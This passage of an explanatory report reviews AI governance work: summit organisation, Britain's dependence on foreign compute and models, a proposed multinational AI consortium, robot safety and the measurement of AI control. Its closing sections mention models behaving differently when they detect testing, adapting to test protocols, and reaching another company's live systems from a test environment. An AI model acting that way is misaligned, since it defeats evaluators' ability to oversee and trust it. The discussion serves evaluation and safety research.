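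Membership of Track 1 would depend on criteria such as a country's AI capability, the companies under its jurisdiction, its experts and its regulation. The authors suggested 15 countries and the EU, including India and the United Arab Emirates but no country from Africa or Latin America. This omission is the hardest part of the plan to defend, because the excluded countries would have to live with the risks of frontier AI without a say in the main negotiation. The authors responded that these countries already have a voice in the UN and other global bodies.

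The rest of the plan dealt with organisation. Some of it has since happened:

| Question | Proposal in 2025 | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Who hosts? | Regions take turns, and core countries within each region bid two years ahead | Switzerland will host in 2027 and the UAE in 2028 |
| Who takes part? | A core group on frontier AI and a wider group on public benefits | No separate core group |
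| Who sets the agenda? | Three successive hosts work together on a multi-year plan, with a core-group committee | Mainly the host, though the UAE will co-chair the 2027 summit |
| Who runs it? | A small lasting team alongside the host's staff | An ad hoc secretariat |
| How often? | Every year, with a technical meeting in between | A 16-month gap before Geneva, and no regular technical meeting |

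The advance choice of hosts is the clearest match with the memo's proposals. Aletihad's *UAE strengthens its global leadership as host of 2028 AI Summit* (2026) reported the UAE's two roles in February 2026, a little more than a year before the first and about two years before the second. Co-chairing also gives the next host a part in the current summit, which is close to what the memo proposed. There is no sign that the governments acted because of the memo, though, and they had their own reasons. France and India had both used their summits to attract investment. Switzerland isn't on the memo's suggested list of core countries, so it could not have bid under the plan, but it does fit the memo's preference for neutral venues that the major AI powers would be willing to attend.

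The gaps between summits have instead grown from about six months to nine, then 12, and now 16. After the Paris summit, de Zoete argued in the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *AIGI Spring Newsletter* that "we can't wait 12 months", because companies were releasing new models every quarter. He wanted a summit every six months, more often than the memo he had just co-written proposed. The UN's scientific panel estimated in July 2026 that the software tasks AI agents can handle double in size every four to seven months. At that rate, they would double at least twice between the New Delhi and Geneva summits.

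On 15 July 2026, Velasco, Schuler and colleagues (2026) published a follow-up to *The Future of the AI Summit Series*, with "One Year Later" added to the title. They welcomed the growth in attendance and the early naming of hosts, but found that informal organisation and host-driven agendas still limited the summits' effect on policy. They again asked for two tracks, a more durable secretariat, joint agenda-setting and technical meetings. They worried that larger, more public summits would crowd out steady work on frontier AI. None of the five people from China-based institutions who signed the first memo is among the follow-up's 14 authors.

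The New Delhi summit supports their worry, but it is less clear that better organisation would solve the problem. In 2025 they wrote that keeping governments committed would be "more important than any specific institutional design". A secretariat can keep records and follow up on promises, but it can't make the United States accept international oversight that its government has rejected. A core group on frontier AI would achieve little without the United States, where most of the leading companies are based. The technical meetings look more achievable, since experts can compare evidence before their governments agree on rules.

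*The Future of the AI Summit Series* (2026), a version of the first memo posted in January 2026, still treats the Paris summit as a future event. Citing it by that date makes the analysis look a year newer than it is.

The Swiss plans for the 2027 summit return only partly to frontier AI. BOOM's *Swiss President Announces Geneva As 2027 AI Impact Summit Host* reports that in February 2026 President Guy Parmelin said Geneva would concentrate on international law and commonly accepted global rules. He also urged smaller nations to organise so that a few major powers don't control AI governance, which is hard to reconcile with a restricted core group. The Swiss Federal Office of Communications' *Geneva AI Summit 2027* (2026) set out the programme in August, under the theme "Bridging Innovation and Trust". The two priorities are now the opportunities of AI and its "trustworthy, responsible and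 safe use", and the announcement mentions neither international law nor frontier AI.

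## What do the 2026 pieces argue about access to advanced AI and about its safety?

In 2026 the School's researchers turned from writing about international meetings to asking whether Britain can rely on access to frontier AI. In the same months they wrote two opinion pieces on safety, one about robots and one about whether anyone can measure how far AI is under control.

### The briefing to Parliament

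On 6 July 2026 Trager and Amro Awad, an associate professor of electrical engineering, led a team that briefed MPs and peers in Westminster. The Oxford Martin School's *Oxford researchers warn Parliament* (2026) describes two weaknesses: foreign companies own or control much of the compute in Britain, and they develop and host nearly all frontier models, which they could withdraw.

The researchers estimated that the UK hosts about 4% of the world's AI compute but has sovereign control of only about 0.1%. Sovereign control means that the state could keep using the machines whatever a foreign company or government decided. Awad attributed the gap to the control plane, the software a cloud company uses to check customers' identities, assign machines to jobs, and start and stop the work. A foreign owner could therefore lock British users out of a data centre in Britain remotely, and Awad warned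 that "the physical servers in UK data centres could become unusable".

The School's item gives no method, data source or date for either figure, and it doesn't say what makes a data centre count as sovereign. The 4% is also hard to reconcile with *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (Abecassis, Barry and colleagues, 2025), an earlier memo that the Initiative helped to write. The memo counted the equivalent of 1,079,000 Nvidia H100 chips in the United States in October 2025, about 75% of the world total, and 79,000 in the other six G7 countries combined, or about 5.5%. If Britain alone had 4%, the other five would share 1.5%, slightly less than Germany's Jupiter supercomputer accounts for with its 24,000 chips. Britain may have added capacity quickly after that, or the two teams may have counted different data centres. The claim that Britain controls far less capacity than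 it hosts is safer than either number.

### How Britain lost two models in June

The briefing came just after an example of what the researchers feared. *Frontier AI access is a growing national security question for the UK* (2026), the University of Surrey's summary of a white paper by Alan Woodward and Andrew Rogoyski, gives the clearest account. In June the US Department of Commerce required Anthropic to get a licence before releasing its two most advanced models to any foreign person anywhere. Anthropic couldn't separate foreign users from American ones at short notice, so it turned the models off for everyone. Users in allied countries had no warning. Legal commentators noted that export controls had previously restricted physical products such as high-end processors, but never a live AI service.

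The University of Bristol's *UK Sovereign AI*, written while the models were still down, adds that they were also gone from the big cloud services. Anthropic objected that it had received little detail and saw no evidence of a serious flaw. The University of Surrey says the controls ended on 1 July, but the School described them on 9 July as only partially lifted.

This is strong evidence for the second weakness but not for the first, because nobody shut down a British data centre. A computer owned by the British government would not have helped a firm that relied on one of the two models, because Anthropic keeps the models' weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) and decides where they run.

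### Agreement with the committee

According to the School's item, the conclusions of the House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee "closely echo" the Oxford research. The committee's *Science diplomacy* (2026) came out at 00:01 on 7 July, hours after the briefing, so the committee must already have finished writing it. The committee had opened its inquiry in April 2025 and, according to its notice of an *Oral evidence session* (2025), began hearing witnesses that July.

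The committee's members held similar views months before the briefing. In a Commons debate on 10 March 2026, reprinted in Parallel Parliament's *Technology Sovereignty* (2026), Martin Wrigley suggested that sovereign technology is something a foreign power can't switch off. Chi Onwurah, who chairs the committee, agreed that control matters. So the two groups agreed, but the briefing did not influence the report. Both groups had also seen the restrictions on Anthropic, which the committee used to show how exposed Britain is, as Computer Weekly's *US Anthropic restrictions dent UK tech sovereignty ambition* reports.

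The close timing may not have been a coincidence. The charity Sense about Science, which organised the briefings as part of its Evidence Week, also worked with the committee on a debate about the inquiry on the evening of 7 July, according to the Foundation for Science and Technology's *Science Diplomacy* (2026).

The pieces agree more on the problem than on the solution. Times Higher Education's *UK scientists at risk of losing AI access 'at a whim'* (2026) describes a committee report that covers space and quantum computing as well as AI and asks mainly for a plan. The previous government sorted technologies into those Britain should own, develop with partners or simply buy access to. The Labour government had stopped mentioning this scheme and had no list of partner countries. Keir Starmer, then the outgoing prime minister, argued that publishing a list of technologies would mean "telegraphing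 our specific vulnerabilities to hostile actors". The committee replied that secrecy was probably hiding little from Russia or China while keeping British firms uninformed, and that ministers could share sensitive details with Parliament's intelligence committee. It also criticised the government's idea of sovereignty as leverage, under which Britain can have a sovereign capability without owning every part of the technology.

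Wymes (2026), a programme manager at the School, describes a less formal event in *What Evidence Week Taught Us About Engaging with Parliament* than the School's headline about warning Parliament suggests. Six stands ran at once in a room off Westminster Hall, with AI sovereignty alongside subjects such as prescribing errors. The team had prepared for months to get its message across in under five minutes, but few conversations followed the script. Some visitors knew the subject in detail and others were new to it, and they asked about anything from national security to skills. When one meeting moved online at short notice, two of the team took it in the café. Wymes thought the most valuable result was probably the relationships that began at the event, and doesn't mention any MP who changed position or any policy that followed.

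### Would the two remedies work?

The researchers' first remedy is sovereign control of the compute that critical national functions need. This would deal with the control plane directly, since a foreign cloud company can't lock anyone out of machines it doesn't run. Britain would still have to import the chips, but those already installed would keep working after an export ban. The School's item doesn't specify which functions are critical, how much compute they need or what it would cost. In June the government launched a £1.1 billion plan for AI hardware. Even if all of that went on computers, it would cover only about half the cost of a leading cluster in 2025, which Abecassis and colleagues put at $3 billion. But running a finished model takes much less compute than developing one, so a reserve for essential services could be far smaller.

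The reserve would also need a model to run. Woodward and Rogoyski recommend running frontier AI locally as protection against a "foreign kill switch", and they want governments, not companies, to negotiate guarantees of access. Open-weight models, which anyone can download, are the obvious fallback. But the United States has reportedly considered restricting the use of Chinese open models at home. If it asked its allies to do the same, it would control both Britain's main supply of AI and its backup. Giving up Chinese models would also leave Britain with a weaker backup. According to Sebastian Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (December 2026), the best open model, which is Chinese, was about three months behind the best public closed models, and the best American open model was about six months behind.

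The second remedy is much more ambitious. Britain would join other middle powers, including Canada, France, Japan and South Korea, to build the next generation of frontier AI. The project would follow the examples of CERN, the European physics laboratory, and Airbus, the European aircraft maker. The idea takes up one paragraph in the School's item, but Abecassis and colleagues had worked it out in more detail the previous November. The 29 authors include seven members of the Initiative, as well as Yoshua Bengio.

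They begin by arguing that a country that can't build frontier models must choose between dependency and weakness. It can buy models from the United States or China, which leaves it open to data theft, worse terms or a sudden cut-off, or it can limit its use of them and fall behind economically and militarily.

Their case for pooling rests on how the costs work. The cost of running a model rises with the number of users, so each country can pay for its own. The cost of developing one is the same however many people use it, so a group of countries can share a bill that none of them could afford alone. To estimate the bill, they took recent costs and assumed that past growth would continue, at 2.4 times a year for a leading training run and 1.9 times a year for a leading cluster:

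| Projected cost | 2025 | 2026 | 2027 | 2028 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training run | $0.5bn | $1.1bn | $2.8bn | $6.6bn |
| Compute cluster | $3bn | $5.7bn | $10.8bn | $20.6bn |

These prices are for one run and one cluster, and a leading company may pay for several of each in a year. They may also be too low, since the authors report that Anthropic's chief executive expected runs costing $5 billion to $10 billion by 2026. The authors count more than €20 billion in EU commitments, about enough for one leading cluster in 2028, while American companies expected to spend over $300 billion on AI infrastructure in 2025. They argue that the partnership needn't match this spending, because DeepSeek and Mistral came fairly close to the frontier for less, and that it could bet on new methods.

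Their argument about talent is weaker than it looks. They found that 87 of the 100 most-cited machine-learning researchers come from or work in countries other than the United States and China. But that total includes people who left countries such as Canada or France for American jobs, and they might not move back.

Chips are a more serious problem. According to a note in the memo, the plan assumes continued access to advanced hardware, much of it sold by American companies. The US government used export controls on processors long before it used them on Anthropic's models, so the partnership's members would still depend on that government, which the partnership was meant to prevent, although they would be harder to cut off overnight.

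CERN and Airbus show that countries can share the cost and control of a large technical project. But CERN has no rival releasing a better product every few months, and an airliner stays in service for decades. Abecassis and colleagues accept that such precedents would need significant changes to work at the speed of AI. They also say that the investment is "not all-or-nothing", since even a partnership that fell short would produce skilled people, data and infrastructure. But they say that only models competitive with the frontier would reduce the members' dependency and weakness, so a partnership that fell short would not solve the problem that justifies the project.

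Woodward and Rogoyski think that competing with the United States and China is nearly impossible because both have invested so much. They are thinking mainly of a single mid-sized country, and Trager's team agrees that no middle power is likely to reach the frontier alone. The two groups disagree about whether middle powers could close enough of the gap by pooling resources. Woodward and Rogoyski would direct new spending to basic security, because the recorded AI-assisted attacks exploited unpatched systems and default passwords. They also want ministers to add the loss of frontier AI to the national risk register and to procurement terms. Theirs is the stronger plan for the next few years, because these steps are cheap, Britain could start on them at once, and none of them rules out joining a consortium later.

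They cite Galileo, the satellite navigation system Europe built merely because the United States might deny it the GPS signal, to warn Washington that unexplained restrictions push even allies into costly duplication. But this precedent also helps the other side, because it shows that allies can complete such a project.

### Robots that take instructions in words

Barez's opinion piece of 15 June 2026 is about AI that is only starting to reach people, in robots for homes and hospitals. He opens with a humanoid robot that had just run a half-marathon in Beijing in 50 minutes and 26 seconds, almost seven minutes faster than the human record. The best robot time a year earlier was over two and a half hours. The robot had a mapped course, its own lane and a support crew, and Barez worries about robots in places with none of these.

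Older industrial robots repeat a fixed program, so engineers can work out everywhere the arm will go and put a cage around it. Newer robots use foundation models, the general-purpose systems behind chatbots, to interpret a spoken request and make a plan for the room they are in, which nobody can map in advance. Barez argues that self-driving cars are a poor guide for regulators because roads have lanes, signals and well-defined laws, while a kitchen or a hospital ward has nothing equivalent.

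Barez and colleagues in the United States found that the safeguards developers build into these models do not reliably prevent dangerous behaviour once a model controls a robot. He explains that developers designed the safeguards for text, where some outputs are unacceptable whoever asks for them. But tilting a kettle is the same movement whether the water goes into a mug or onto a child's hand, so a filter that checks only the command can't distinguish the two. Physical mistakes may also be impossible to undo. Barez overstates the contrast a little, since chatbots need context too. For example, the right response to a question about lethal doses depends on whether a nurse or someone in despair is asking. But a robot has to judge its surroundings in real time, which is harder. *Beyond alignment: Why robotic foundation models need context-aware safety*, a research paper on the Initiative's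 publications list, addresses the same theme.

Barez proposes separating safety from the model's decisions by adding protective layers that work even when the AI is wrong, such as a physical emergency brake and zones around people that a robot's arms can't enter. This is a sound principle for a robot that carries boxes or mops floors. It is harder to apply to the care work he also has in mind, because a robot that helps an old person out of bed has to touch them, and stopping suddenly halfway through the lift could injure them. The zones may also fall short in his own kettle example, since water could reach the person even if the arm stayed outside the zone.

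Barez writes that current rules in Britain, the United States and the EU "appear completely unprepared". If a robot hurts someone, the person who gave the command, the manufacturer and the developer of the model could each blame the others. Product liability, warranty and consumer protection law seem to apply, but nobody has tested them on such a case. He expects companies to put speed ahead of caution until regulators decide who pays. He doesn't discuss any particular statute, and existing laws can apply to such a case even if they haven't been tested on one. The EU's revised Product Liability Directive, adopted in 2024, treats software, including AI, as a product and covers products that go on sale after 9 December 2026. It still leaves open how a court would divide the blame.

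### Can anyone tell whether AI is escaping control?

The other piece on safety, *Flying blind into the AI age* (Osborne and Barez, 2026), appeared on 21 September 2026, during a public argument about whether AI was slipping out of human control. Osborne and Barez argued that nobody can answer that question with the instruments now available. They thought better instruments offered a realistic way to rein in both AI and the companies that own it. Earlier that month, a researcher, Jacob Coxon, had resigned from Anthropic with a warning about human extinction, which the Center for AI Safety covered in *AISN #81* (September 2026). In *Is AI really getting out of control?*, written for the think tank Chatham House, Krasodomski (2026) thought people should take Anthropic's own warning seriously but not use it as cover for entrenching American labs or escalating the rivalry with China.

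*Maike Osborne*, a profile for the Future of Life Institute, gives Osborne's fuller reasons for distrusting current measurements of AI systems. Most evaluations produce a single score on a fixed set of questions, without stating how uncertain the score is or how long it will remain valid. The usual statistical methods assume that the system being tested stays the same and that each test is independent of the others. But AI systems learn, act on their surroundings and may help build their successors. They may also behave differently when they can tell they are being tested.

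If a model completes *n* independent tests without a dangerous act, an evaluator can be 95% confident that the true rate of such acts is below roughly 3/*n*. After 300 clean tests, the limit is about 1%, which would still allow 10,000 dangerous acts in a million uses. This calculation assumes that the tests resemble real use. If the model behaves better when it detects a test, the results are weak evidence of how it behaves elsewhere.

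Osborne proposes treating evaluation as Bayesian inference, in which an evaluator starts with an estimate and a stated uncertainty, then revises both as evidence arrives. The evaluator would also use the current estimate to choose the next test, since no one can run every test. The resulting claim about a model would be open to audit and list its assumptions. It would also have an expiry date, because each update to the model makes the old evidence less relevant. Such measurement could also restrain companies, several of which have promised to add safeguards if a model reaches a certain level of danger. How well those promises work depends on how accurately monitoring detects that a model has reached that level.

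By late 2026 evaluators could measure quite a lot about what models can do. The AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* tracks how well models perform simplified versions of AI research and self-replication, in which a system copies itself onto other computers. METR, an American evaluator, reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (November 2026) that public models succeeded about half the time on some tasks that take a skilled person up to 27 hours.

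Tests of hacking ability show both the models' progress and the difficulty of measuring it. The University of Surrey cites figures from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre showing that in March the best public models could complete more than half the steps needed in a simulated attack on a company network. In December the AI Security Institute reported in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* that two OpenAI models had broken into its hardest simulated network in every completed run. The models had their safeguards switched off and faced no defenders, and a setup error gave them extra access at the start. The result is still alarming, but a test that the best models always pass can no longer show which of them is more dangerous, so the institute needs a harder one.

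Osborne and Barez's claim is therefore largely right if it is about control, but too pessimistic if it is about ability. Control depends on what a model will do when nobody is watching and whether people could stop it, and a hacking test can't establish either. People also don't agree on what "loss of control" means. Chin, who works with the Initiative, Chiodo and colleagues (2026) set out to explain the term in *Reframing AI loss of control*. The University of Surrey mentions a case in which an American developer's models got out of a test environment and reached another company's live systems. Many people said the models had "gone rogue", but the developer had misconfigured the safety measures. People will have to agree on what they are measuring before better instruments can settle whether that case counts as AI escaping control.

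Improved tests may not stay accurate for long, either. Gasser and colleagues (2026) argue in *AI's Measurement Trap* that an AI model can adapt to a testing protocol more reliably than people do, so stricter protocols reduce the problem without removing it. They want testing bodies to watch for signs that their tests are losing accuracy and to revise them when that happens. Osborne's expiry dates would help because they force a fresh look at old results, but they wouldn't give an evaluator the right to inspect a model or the power to delay its release. Leading companies had already promised outside evaluators access to their operations when Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* asked in September 2026 how to make sure that the results would be useful.
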